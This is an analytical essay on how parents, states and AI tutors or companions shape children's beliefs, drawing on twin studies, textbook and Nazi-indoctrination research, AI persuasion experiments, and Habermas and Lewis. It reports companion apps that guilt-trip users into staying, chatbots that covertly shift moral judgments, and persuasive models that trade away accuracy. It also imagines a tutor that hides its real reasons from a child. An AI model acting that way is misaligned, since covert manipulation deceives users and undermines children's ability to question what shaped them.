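In *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time*, Hatemi, Funk and colleagues (2009) used the twin method to study how genetic and family influences on political attitudes change with age. They combined repeated measurements of the same twins through childhood and adolescence with a separate sample of adult twins. Between the ages of nine and seventeen, the influence of the shared family environment grew strongly, and they found no genetic influence. A sizeable genetic influence appeared in the early twenties among those who had left their parents' home. It remained stable for the rest of adult life, while the family's influence shrank.

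A likely explanation is that a fifteen-year-old lives in surroundings her parents picked, whereas by twenty-five she has chosen her own friends, job and city, partly according to her temperament. Presumably no gene for conservatism switches on when she leaves home, and as Hecker points out, a heritable trait needn't have a gene of its own. However, the adult twins were different people from the teenagers and came from earlier generations, so some of the change may be a difference between generations rather than an effect of growing up.

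The family's influence lasts into adulthood. Marginal Revolution's *Your political views are not your own* (2021) quotes a study of 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over thirty. Adoptive parents pass on no genes to their children, so if parent and child are alike, the home is the most likely reason, unless an agency matched them. The researchers found that parents influenced most of the seven attitudes measured in their grown children, both through genes and in other ways. The parental environment had its largest effect on general political orientation and egalitarianism, and genes had theirs on social liberalism and religiousness.

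The result for religiousness may surprise parents who have worked for years to raise devout children. But how devout a person is differs from which church they belong to, and denomination is not passed on genetically. A child born into a Methodist family may know the hymns because her parents taught her, while her enthusiasm for them may come partly from her genes.

Adults' political views also keep changing. PsyPost's *Twin study sheds light on what influences shifts in political ideology* describes research that measured twins' views ten years apart. Genes and environment both helped keep views stable, but changes came mainly from environment. Other people therefore still have plenty of opportunity to influence someone whose upbringing hasn't settled her politics by the time she leaves home.

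### A new politics textbook in China

Governments, unlike parents, can give millions of children the same lessons and then write the exam. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new high school politics textbooks, openly aiming to give students what the education ministry called "a correct worldview". Some provinces switched years before others, and students in the same province who started high school a year apart could have entirely different courses.

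*Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used this timing as a natural experiment. In 2013 the researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University who had started high school between 2006 and 2009. They compared students from provinces like Hebei who just got the new books with slightly older students who just missed them. Because younger students everywhere might trust officials more, the researchers also compared the same age groups in provinces such as Guangxi, where no student in the sample had used the new books, and counted only the extra change in provinces like Hebei.

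Students who had used the new books trusted officials more and thought bribery less common. They saw China as more democratic, in line with new chapters on voting for village heads and people's congresses. The word "election" appeared twice in the old books and 120 times in the new ones. These students were also more sceptical of free markets, and fewer owned stocks or bonds. Where the new books changed attitudes, the shift was about 10 to 20% of a standard deviation.

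Cantoni and colleagues also calculated a persuasion rate for each question, the share of students who would not otherwise have held the intended view but came to hold it because of the new course. The median across all questions, including those on which the course failed, was 8%. The rate was over 20% on more than a quarter of the questions. For comparison, earlier research put Fox News's persuasion rate with American voters at roughly 3 to 8%.

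These students were good at exams, so they might have been repeating what they had learned to write. The researchers tried to prevent this by asking for opinions in ways that exams did not, and the answers don't look like recitation. For example, 65% of students rated their trust in local government at three or lower on a five-point scale. Trust in banks, charities and people in general hardly changed, which suggests that the new chapters on government, rather than a general rise in trust, changed students' views of government.

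A bigger worry is that fewer than one in five of the university's undergraduates answered the online survey. The researchers later sent recruiters round the dormitories with a paper version and got answers from 347 of 446 students who hadn't taken part before. The effects on trust in officials and views of markets looked similar in this group. The effects on students' political activity, and on their views of whether ordinary people can judge their leaders well, were quite different, so those results deserve less weight.

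The course also failed at some of its aims. Students didn't become clearly more attached to a shared Chinese identity. Their support for protecting the environment fell slightly, if it changed at all, perhaps because they thought environmental protection would hinder economic growth, which the government also wanted.

Other Chinese students might have changed their views more or less than those at Peking University, who had learned their textbooks unusually well but also have a reputation for being liberal and critical of the government. The Communist Party was responsible for both the old and the new textbooks, so the study measures the effect of revising a political education, not the effect of that education as a whole. Still, the revision shifted the opinions of some of the country's cleverest students, although they knew who had written the books and could look things up online.

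### Growing up under the Nazis

Nazi Germany went much further. Teachers brought race into every subject, membership of the Hitler Youth became compulsory, and 45 of the 105 pages in its official training handbook dealt with racial ideology. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) tests for lasting effects of this indoctrination using two national surveys, from 1996 and 2006. The surveys covered about 5,300 people with German parents and grandparents, in 264 towns and cities.

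Voigtländer and Voth counted someone as a committed antisemite if the person gave one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they share the blame for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims. About 10% of people born in the 1930s met that definition, compared with about 4% of the whole sample. The gap between the 1930s group and everyone else was 5.8 percentage points after adjusting for education and other differences. It falls to 3.9 points when Germans born from 1950 onwards are excluded, which is probably the fairer comparison because younger Germans are less antisemitic in general.

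People born in the 1920s spent more of their youth under the Nazis, so one would expect them to be at least as extreme. Their average views of Jews were more hostile, and the women included more committed antisemites than usual, but the men didn't. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that many of the most fanatical young men volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died in the war. As evidence, they show that fewer men born in the 1920s survived in places where there had been more attacks on Jews.

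The adults around a child seem to have made a large difference. Between 1890 and 1912, long before the Nazis, several parties ran for parliament on little except hostility to Jews. Even in towns where these parties had won no votes, people born in the 1930s were about four percentage points more likely than others to be committed antisemites. The estimated gap was about eight points where the parties had won a tenth of the vote. Children in those towns may have heard much the same views at home as at school. Alfons Heck, who rose high in the Hitler Youth, later wrote that his generation "never had a chance unless our parents were brave enough to resist".

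Voigtländer and Voth infer by elimination that schools and youth groups caused most of the effect, because it was no larger in towns with more radios, cinema seats or party members per head. Nearly every German child went through Nazi schooling, so there is no comparison group without it. Children born in the 1930s also lived through bombing, hunger and defeat, which could also have embittered them. But the war alone wouldn't easily explain why the gap was larger where antisemitic parties had done well before 1914.

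Nine in ten people from the worst-affected decade were not committed antisemites by this definition, although a dictatorship had controlled their schools, their youth clubs and much of what they saw and heard. But the youngest were only six when the war ended, and they then had at least fifty years to change their minds in a country that had officially rejected Nazism. Nobody knows how many held such views in 1945. Voigtländer and Voth also found more antisemitism than they expected among people born after the war, including those born after 1975, in towns where the indoctrination had worked best. Some people who were children in 1940 may therefore have passed on what they had learned.

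### Why parents don't get their way more often

Nora will live with her father for about eighteen years, and for the first several she will believe nearly everything he tells her. He will probably still fail to pass on much of what he thinks. He faces several ordinary obstacles, and an AI tutor would face only some of them.

One limit on a father's influence is that he is tired and inconsistent. Nora's father tells her that honesty matters, then lies about her age at the ticket office. Jennings and colleagues found that more consistent parents pass on more of their politics, and most parents aren't very consistent. An AI could remove this limit almost completely, since it could give the same answer every time and remember what Nora had said about the subject last spring.

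Nora will also move out, at about the age when Hatemi and colleagues saw the family's influence weaken. But an AI tutor could go to college with her on her phone, help with her essays and advise her about the people she was dating. Studies of today's adults can't show what would happen to her beliefs then, because hardly any of those adults kept a childhood teacher after leaving home.

A child's temperament limits how far other people can shape her beliefs. A cautious child and a reckless one can hear the same sermon and come away with different ideas, and a parent may take years to notice what works with each. Even a very good AI tutor probably couldn't change a child's temperament, but it could try many approaches and keep the one that worked on her. Her temperament would therefore limit the tutor's influence less than it limits a parent's.

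Friends limit how much parents can shape a teenager's beliefs, partly because teenagers badly want other teenagers to like them. An AI companion could compete for the hours Nora would have spent with her friends, or prepare her to argue with them, but it couldn't easily give her the approval she wants from them. AI companions would therefore probably weaken this limit on parents without removing it.

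Other sources of information can strongly influence children even when their parents care a lot about what they believe. Robinson notes that immigrant parents and their children often adapt to a new country at different speeds, which can leave them further apart in their values than parents and children in other families. An AI couldn't remove this limit on parents' influence unless adults also cut the child off from other people, books and websites, as some closed communities try to do. But the AI could tell her about an opposing view before anyone else did and explain what was wrong with it.

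Many parents also refrain from using their strongest means of pressure. Robinson cites a study of mothers and daughters in Luxembourg in which the mothers' affection didn't seem to depend on whether the two agreed about values. A companion would have the same restraint only if its builders chose to give it that restraint.

Children also change their parents. If Nora gives up meat at twelve, her father may argue with her for a month, then learn to cook lentils, and half agree with her by the time she is fifteen. A tutor with fixed instructions to argue for eating meat would not be influenced by her in this way.

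## How far can AI tutors and companions shape what children believe?

Most American children aged nine and over have talked to a chatbot. Researchers know fairly precisely how much a chatbot can change an adult's opinion in ten minutes, but they have barely begun to measure how chatbots affect children's beliefs. Any answer for children therefore rests partly on experiments with adults and partly on research into how much children use, like and trust chatbots.

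### How many children use AI

*AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026) surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. About 86% had used AI in some form, and 24% used it every day. Two thirds had used a chatbot, including 58% of the 9- to 12-year-olds.

The closest figures for the use of AI tutors are for the use of AI in schoolwork. Of the children who used AI, 85% had used it for schoolwork, and 21% did so every day. But this includes children who paste in an essay question and copy out the answer, so the share with a tutor that gets to know them over many sessions must be smaller.

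A separate survey gave lower figures for younger children, perhaps because it was about their free time. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), 36% of nine-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Children who had used AI the day before the survey had spent about an hour with it.

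The use of AI companions is harder to measure. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 72% of American teenagers had used one. But in Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), only 16% said they had used a chatbot for casual conversation, and 12% for emotional support or advice. The surveys probably differ over what counts as a companion, since a teenager can treat ChatGPT as a friend or use a character app only for jokes. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) describes a British survey in which 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said that talking to a chatbot felt like talking to a friend. The figure was 50% among children with special educational needs or a serious health condition.

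None of these surveys included four-year-olds like Nora.

### What one conversation does to an adult

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; also published in *Science*) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, chatted with one of 19 language models that researchers had told to argue for a particular position, and then rated the statement again. After an average of nine minutes, participants were about 9.4 points closer to that position than people who had no such conversation. Talking to a model was 41 to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36 to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

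The researchers also varied the models and their instructions to see what made them more persuasive:

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, which differed only in its later training | 3.5 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Sending only the replies most likely to persuade (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
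| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The third row is the most relevant to Nora's tutor, which chose its tone of voice based on what had worked. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,000 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. The chatbot then drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger commercial one. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. So a company could build a persuasive tutor without the most advanced AI if it had a record of which replies had worked.

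Gains in persuasion came with some loss of accuracy. Fact-checking software rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made many more claims, and their accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at first, and about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

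The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. After the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, models that made more false ones were no more persuasive. Telling one model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive either, although this was a weak test because its share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. If this is right, a law requiring AI tutors to be accurate would be good for children's knowledge but do little to limit how far a tutor could shift their opinions.

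Newer experiments suggest that an AI may not need to write at length to persuade people. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied conversations in which an AI argued people out of conspiracy theories. When told to be concise, the AI wrote half as many words and made about a third fewer claims, but it was about as persuasive. Only removing the facts clearly weakened its effect. This matters for children because few nine-year-olds would read 300-word replies about housing policy, but they might well listen to three short facts about a subject that interests them, such as sharks.

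Losing a false belief is also different from learning to judge what is true. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that such conversations built no lasting skill at telling true stories from false ones. A tutor could similarly correct many of Nora's mistakes without making her better at noticing new ones.

In their 2026 contests between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could change people's behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more than a comparison group, while those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. On political questions, AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less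 about the issue, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4. Such a small difference among adults is weak evidence of how children would behave, even though children know little about most issues.

### From one conversation to thousands

A child with a tutor would have thousands of conversations with it, and nobody has run an experiment that long. The effect would depend heavily on how often they talked. Suppose each conversation moves an opinion by 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift remains after a month. With one conversation a month, the opinion would settle about 7 points from where it started, measured just before each new conversation. With one a week, it would settle about 39 points away, because less of the shift would fade between conversations.

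The true figure for weekly chats is almost certainly lower, since people don't move 10 points every week in response to arguments they have already heard. But if each weekly chat moved the opinion by only 2 points, the opinion would still settle about 8 points away, slightly further than if a monthly chat moved it by 10. Weak influence on a child every few days could therefore matter more than the strong, rare influence researchers usually measure.

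Repetition could also make a tutor less persuasive. A teenager who has heard the same opinion from a tutor fifty times may stop listening, as teenagers often do with their parents.

### Moral judgments

Most people think opinions about housing policy are also easier to change than values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change the moral judgments of 53 young adults in Hong Kong, whose average age was 23. The participants rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who did poor work. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that secretly argued for a more lenient rating if theirs was above five, and for a stricter one if it was below. They discussed four other acts with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

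When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7. Ratings of the other acts hardly changed.

These results look alarming because the effects didn't fade as those of political persuasion usually do. But the ratings might have shifted even without the chatbot's influence. When people rate anything twice, very high and very low ratings tend to drift towards the middle the second time. This chatbot always pushed towards the middle, and the comparison acts started near the middle, so their ratings had less room to drift. Teng and colleagues write that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but a chatbot that pushed in a random direction would have been a better test.

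Participants also rated the two chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, and the paper infers from this that they didn't notice the persuasion. That is weak evidence, since people can like someone they know is trying to persuade them. Still, if the effect is real, it occurred in people who had already had two decades to form their moral views.

### Apps that won't let go

Companies that run companion apps usually earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six popular apps respond when someone tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the companion and then say goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the companion tried to hold the user back, such as by making the user feel guilty for going so soon, hinting at a secret or offering to show a selfie.

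The researchers then tested such replies on 3,300 American adults. After people said goodbye, the most effective replies kept them engaged up to 14 times as much as an ordinary farewell did. People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment, and many said the experience made them more likely to give up the app.

These tactics give a companion more time to change what users believe about God or politics, though the tactics themselves don't change those beliefs. The experiments included no children. A nine-year-old who has learned that it is rude to walk away from someone who is upset might find it harder to leave than an adult would, or might leave without hesitation.

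### Whom children believe

Small children don't believe everyone equally. Psychologists such as Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris have shown children two people, one of whom calls a ball a ball while the other calls it a shoe. The two people then give different names to an object the children don't recognize. By about four, most children prefer the name from the person who was right about the ball.

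Later researchers replaced one of the people with a robot. Anna-Elisabeth Baumann and colleagues (2023) found that five-year-olds would rather learn a new word from a robot that had been right than from a person who had been wrong, while three-year-olds showed no clear preference. The five-year-olds' preference is sensible, but it means that being human doesn't automatically give Nora's father an advantage over a tutor that makes fewer mistakes.

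Children also give in to machines in situations where adults don't. In 2018, Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues repeated Solomon Asch's experiment, in which people compare the lengths of lines after hearing others give a wrong answer. Adults often went along with other people but not with a group of small humanoid robots. Children aged seven to nine did go along with the robots, even though the robots were obviously wrong. They got 87% of the answers right when alone but only 75% with the robots present, and about three quarters of their mistakes matched the robots' answers. Some of these children may have repeated the robots' answer without believing it, and a group of robots in the room puts more pressure on a child than a single voice from a tablet.

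Many children overestimate what chatbots know. In Common Sense Media's March survey, only 35% knew that AI can't tell true statements from false ones, and about half had heard from a school or teacher how to judge whether AI information was trustworthy. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which some middle schoolers thought a chatbot was always correct. Most adults probably share some of these misconceptions, but they have more experience of being misled.

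### Friendly machines and worried parents

Trust in a chatbot depends on its manner as well as its accuracy. For *I am here for you* (2025), adolescents read conversations with two chatbots and rated how much they trusted and felt close to each. One chatbot behaved like a friend, and the other was open about being a machine. According to Neugnot-Cerioli, the friendlier style appealed to them more, especially if they were anxious or got on badly with their family and friends. Because they only read the conversations, the experiment shows which chatbot they preferred but not which would change their minds. Still, the children with the fewest people to contradict a chatbot may also be the most drawn to one that acts like a friend.

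Berkane and colleagues analysed 1,628 Reddit posts about young people's use of AI companions. Teenagers raised attachment and dependence more than any other risk, in 19% of their posts, and 27% mentioned emotional support as a benefit. Only 5% of parents' posts mentioned emotional support, while 47% mentioned sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. The researchers think parents notice what stands out in a chat log and overlook ordinary exchanges, such as a girl complaining about her best friend. This explanation seems plausible, though just 139 of the posts came from parenting forums and people who post on Reddit aren't typical of parents or teenagers. A companion's passing remarks about religion or marriage would be just as easy to miss.

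Yu and colleagues showed real conversations between young people and AI characters to parents and child development specialists. The parents worried, among other things, that a companion would promote values about sex and politics that conflicted with their family's. They tended to react to a single alarming message, while the specialists looked for patterns over weeks. The specialists' approach is better suited to detecting gradual influence, because a companion could change a child's view of marriage without sending any message that would alarm a parent.

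An AI can also change which people a child learns from. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI. In some classrooms, children had begun to ask the AI their questions instead of asking one another, and quieter pupils asked their teachers even less than before. A child in such a class might hear fewer of other people's opinions, even without adopting any of the AI's.

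### Thirty days with a simulated child

Waiting ten years to see how AI companions affect a generation is impractical, so *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used simulated young people. Six AI models each talked to simulated users aged 3 to 29 for thirty simulated days. After each day, the software updated the user's state of mind and scored the model's behaviour from 0 (unsafe) to 4 (safe).

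The models scored worst on trust, averaging 2.64, and next worst on emotional dependence, averaging 2.78. With simulated three- to six-year-olds, they scored only 2.24 on keeping the child from treating them as an authority on everything. They did better with simulated users aged 7 to 18 than with the youngest group or young adults.

A simulation like this can show how a model talks to someone who sounds like a lonely eight-year-old, and whether it encourages the user to ask a parent. It is inexpensive and puts no child at risk. But it can't show what a real eight-year-old would come to believe, because the simulated child changes only in ways that reflect the designers' assumptions and the underlying model's predictions about how children change.

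Shen and colleagues also conclude that short tests make companions look safer than they are. Their evidence is the share of trials in which the average score so far was at least as high as the score on day one. This share is 100% on day one by definition, and by day thirty it had dropped to between 38% and 56%, depending on the model. But if a model's scores varied only at random, about half the trials would start with a better day than usual, and the share would drop to about 50% without any real decline. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the companions got worse, though long tests may still catch problems that short ones miss.

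### Tutors that raise grades, or don't

The best experiments with real students concern schoolwork, and the results of three randomised trials from 2026 differed widely. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, Google DeepMind reported that pupils whose teachers led sessions with its Gemini tutor for eight weeks gained 0.26 standard deviations in maths, more than they would normally gain in a year. The strongest students benefited most. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low found only small gains in 18 Tennessee middle schools that used Khan Academy with an AI tutor, much like the gains from Khan Academy without one. Students seldom used the tutor. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues found that access to a tutor at an American university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

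These trials measured test scores and grades, not values. A pupil can learn fractions from a tutor for years without encountering any religious views it might express. The trials do show that a tutor's influence depends heavily on the adults around it, because it can only influence children who use it. Teachers in Sierra Leone sat pupils down with the tutor, whereas most of the Tennessee students didn't use theirs.

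Researchers could easily add questions about beliefs to a trial of this kind. For example, they might randomly assign some families a tutor that answers religious questions by explaining what different people believe, and other families a tutor that tells the child to ask a parent. After a year, they could ask the children what they thought about heaven and how sure they were. A company might reasonably choose either approach anyway, so the trial would expose no child to anything unusual. It would have to be large, because the difference between the groups after a year would probably be small.

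Research on protecting children is also thin. Saha and colleagues found that, in the studies they reviewed, researchers had built few of the proposed safeguards and tested even fewer. The tests often measured whether the software worked rather than whether it protected children from harm.

### Do children resist persuasion as adults do?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who wrote a book arguing that people are less gullible than most of us think, doubts that AI will change many minds. In an interview included in Wiblin and Rodriguez's *AGI disagreements and misconceptions* (2025), he says that persuaders already have far more material than anyone will read. They lack people's attention, and having a machine write another thousand articles doesn't get them more. He adds that people mostly choose to read things they already agree with. By his account, fake news makes up at most 2 or 3%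 of what circulates on social networks, and its readers are mainly partisans who already held those views.

Mercier accepts that some opinions change a great deal, as those on gay marriage have over the past forty years. He thinks this happens only when everyone discusses a subject for a long time and people hear arguments from family, friends and colleagues. He also says he knows much less about language models than about misinformation.

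His point about attention fits children's free time fairly well. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's report, only 15% of the 9- to 12-year-olds who used AI said they enjoyed it a lot. Asked which one platform they couldn't live without, 4% of children of all ages chose ChatGPT, while 66% of the 9- to 12-year-olds chose YouTube. But children have less control over their time than adults do. If a school gives its pupils an AI tutor for two hours a day, they spend that time with it whether or not they would have chosen to, even if they don't always pay attention.

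Adults who sit through a persuasive conversation also resist it less than one might expect. Hackenburg and colleagues report that among people who initially opposed the position they heard, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to a human persuader. Most of that effect later faded. Mercier denied that many people would have a good personal conversation of this kind, not that one could change someone's mind. Children who use AI tutors and companions are already having such conversations, although mostly about homework.

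Mercier thinks influence does work when it comes from people close to you over a long time, which is roughly what a companion offers a child who regards it as a friend. Adults also tend to reject claims that contradict what they already believe, but Nora may never have thought about whether animals have souls, in which case the first answer she hears won't contradict any of her beliefs.

Mercier also argues that messages written for a single person don't spread, because people like to talk about what they have read and watched, and they can't easily do that with something nobody else has seen. This may protect children from a companion that tells each of them something different. It offers less protection against a popular tutor's default settings, because thirty classmates who have all had the same answer about heaven can repeat it to one another at lunch.

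## Is an AI's influence on a child different in kind from a parent's?

Nora's father never asked her whether she wanted to grow up gentle, English-speaking or in his church. Parents can't ask a baby such things, and many of them raise their children badly. They shout, lie and pass on fears from their own parents, and other people mostly let them. Suppose an AI tutor also shapes Nora without asking her, but knows far more about children than her father does and never loses its temper. At first, it is hard to see why the tutor's influence would be worse than her father's.

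Defenders of genetic enhancement have long argued in a similar way that if parents may hire special tutors and send a child to training camps, they may also choose some of her genes. *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom* (2015), a bioethics paper, borrows the name "parents have always done it" for this argument. It seems to suit AI even better than genes, since an AI tutor is a kind of tutor. But if the two kinds of shaping are alike, anything wrong with the AI's is also wrong with some parents', so we can't tell from the likeness alone whether to allow both or restrict both.

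### Why families might prefer the machine

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the researcher Carl Shulman answers the claim that nobody would ever let a robot look after their children by predicting that most families will want robot nannies once the technology is mature. A robot could give a child individual attention at any hour, and individual tutoring is one of the best-established ways to improve children's school performance. It would be funnier and more charismatic than the best nanny alive, and would draw on data from millions of other children. It wouldn't hurt the child or get lazy when the parents left the room, and it could give expert medical care in an emergency.

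Shulman also argues that if incomes were roughly equal, a parent who insisted on a human nanny would have to work about an hour for every hour of care. Few people would spend their days looking after someone else's child in exchange for a stranger's comparatively poor care of their own.

Parents would set the nanny's goals, including how to weigh the child's learning against her enjoyment. They could even adjust how much the child bonded with the nanny rather than with them.

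In *Why We're Surrounding Our Kids with AI*, Collins and Collins say they actively prefer AI companions to human ones for their children, except for siblings, partly because an AI never gets tired or exasperated. They still want human masters for their teenagers' apprenticeships. They built two of the apps they recommend, one of which lets parents choose the subjects it discusses with children who can't yet read.

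Other people are less sure. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman, later asked his Twitter followers about parents who hire a "supernanny" to play with their child because the nanny is better at it. Rodriguez and Wiblin report that about half called this good or acceptable parenting and half called it bad. The nanny in the question was human, so those who objected weren't just reacting to robots.

Shulman may well be right about what parents will choose, but the nanny's influence could still differ in kind from theirs. One way to find out is to imagine weakening the AI until it changes Nora's mind no more than her father does. This would remove any differences of degree, so those that remained would be differences in kind.

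### Whether the grown child can answer back

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas rejects the comparison between upbringing and genetic design because a child can later question and revise the effects of an upbringing, but not those of a genetic design. Suppose a couple want their son to be a mathematician and raise him on puzzles and chess clubs. They do this largely by talking to him, and they have reasons, even if he can't follow them at four. At sixteen he can tell them he would rather play the drums, and by thirty he can work out why mathematics mattered so much to his mother and decide how much of her influence to keep. Habermas thinks this sort of reflection can overcome even neurotic fixations.

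If the couple had instead chosen genes for mathematical talent, their son would have had no part in any conversation about it. He could leave the talent unused and complain to his parents, but he couldn't undo their choice. Habermas calls a genetic programme a "mute and, in a sense, unanswerable fact".

Habermas thinks the damage comes from learning that someone else chose some of your genes, which may leave you feeling that you share the authorship of your life with a stranger. He doesn't suppose that genes fix what a person will do. Critics such as Thomas Nagel asked why a talent someone chose should be harder to live with than one that came by chance. Metapsychology's review of Habermas's book *The Future of Human Nature* objects that it is a mistake to concentrate on the genome, since it is only one of many things that shape an organism. *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom* adds that curing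 a disease before birth also replaces chance with someone's choice, yet Habermas allows it because he thinks we can presume that anyone would consent to avoiding an extreme evil.

These are good objections to treating genes as special, but they don't address whether the child can answer back, which is what matters for a tutor.

Nora's tutor seems at first to belong with upbringing. It uses words, and it will probably explain its reasons more clearly than her father does early in the morning. It may also keep a record of everything it has told her, whereas he will have forgotten most of what he said.

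But Habermas admits in a postscript that some upbringing comes close to genetic design. Parents may drill a gifted child at tennis or the violin before she is old enough to accept or refuse. If the effects are irreversible and push her towards one particular life, he says, people can object to the training on the same grounds as genetic programming. So the objection can apply to talk as well as genes, depending on whether the grown child can still undo the result and how particular a life her parents had in mind.

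A tutor could cross that boundary by talk alone. Suppose it attached Nora to her home town with the same method that ended her hitting in three days, and at twenty she feels sick whenever she thinks of moving away. If her father had done this, he could explain that he was afraid of losing her, and she could tell him that this was unfair. The tutor's honest answer might be that one way of describing the town had worked better than four hundred others, which gives her little to argue with. The reasons it gave her at the time, about friends and family, weren't why it chose those words.

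This is still a difference in degree, because fathers also use charm and tone of voice, and some people never manage to answer back to their parents. Designers could reduce the difference a good deal by having the tutor state what it is trying to teach and give Nora its records when she turns eighteen. They would also have to keep it from instilling strong feelings before she could question them, or she might read the records and feel only grateful.

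### Lewis's Conditioners

In *The Abolition of Man*, lectures published in 1943, C. S. Lewis argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is always the power of some people over others. The owner of an aeroplane, for example, decides who may fly in it, and the people below may be its targets. Lewis worried less about any one child than about future generations. Each generation has some power over the next, which limits that power by rebelling. If one generation could use eugenics and a perfected psychology to make its descendants into whatever it liked, all later generations would be weaker, however good their machines were. Only a small minority, whom Lewis called the Conditioners, would do the planning, so a few hundred people would rule billions.

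Adults have always tried to mould children, but Lewis thought one difference between the Conditioners and older teachers was that the Conditioners would succeed. John Locke had recommended that children wear leaky shoes and avoid poetry, and Lewis was thankful that real mothers, nurses and above all children had been too obstinate to go along with such plans.

The other difference mattered more to Lewis. Older teachers believed that the morality they taught also bound them, and he compared them to grown birds teaching young ones to fly. The Conditioners would choose which morality to produce. They couldn't base that choice on a moral standard, because they would be choosing the standards too, so Lewis concluded that they would follow their own impulses.

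This conclusion seems too strong. A psychologist can know how kindness develops in children and still think people ought to be kind, just as a maths teacher can know how to get a class to believe Pythagoras's theorem without thinking it arbitrary. Lewis's argument works only against people who already believe morality is only a product. Still, the people who write a tutor's answers could drift towards that attitude. They might begin by asking what a child ought to hear about obedience, and a few years later be asking which answer keeps the most families subscribed. That would be a difference in kind, since it would remain however weak the tutor was. But it would lie in the makers' attitude rather than the technology, and a cynical headmaster could share that attitude. Publishing the tutor's aims would help a little, because the makers would find it harder to be cynical about a standard that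 outsiders could hold them to.

The Conditioners' success, by contrast, is a matter of degree. Lewis assumed an all-powerful state with an irresistible technique, and no tutor or government has come close to that. With a weaker technique, children would ignore their educators' plans, as they ignored Locke's.

Letting parents control how AI shapes their children, as Shulman imagines, would address part of Lewis's worry. It would replace a few hundred Conditioners with many millions who disagreed with one another, which would be much safer for the world. But if Nora's father could make her into whatever he pleased, she would be no freer just because someone else controlled the girl next door.

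### A million families and one tutor

Suppose a million families each raise one child, and at eighteen each child rates from 0 to 100 how far people should obey those in charge. Assume for simplicity that every child would answer 50 if nobody influenced them. Each family shifts its child's answer up or down, independently of the others, with a standard deviation of 20 points, so a child ends up about 16 points from 50 on average. But the shifts nearly cancel out across the million children, so their average answer will typically differ from 50 by only 0.02 points (20 divided by the square root of a million).

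Now suppose all the children have the same tutor, which pulls each of them 5 points towards obedience. That is less than a third of a family's typical pull, but it moves the average answer by 5 points too, 250 times as far as the families typically move it. If everyone above 50 votes for the party that promises more order, that party's share rises from half to about 60%, a gain of almost 99,000 votes.

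Parents would find the tutor's effect hard to notice because the differences between the children would not change. A girl from a rebellious family would still be more rebellious than her classmates. A study that only compared the children with one another, as twin studies do, would not detect the effect either.

The parity argument compares one tutor with one father, so it leaves out the common pull of a shared tutor. That pull exists even when the tutor is much weaker than the father, so it differs in kind from a parent's influence. It doesn't differ in kind from every human influence, because real families also watch the same programmes and use the same schools. If the pulls of any two families correlated at only 0.06, shared culture would typically move the average by about 5 points too. A shared tutor would be new in that a few people could choose the direction of its pull and change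 it overnight, whereas China took six years to bring in its new politics textbooks.

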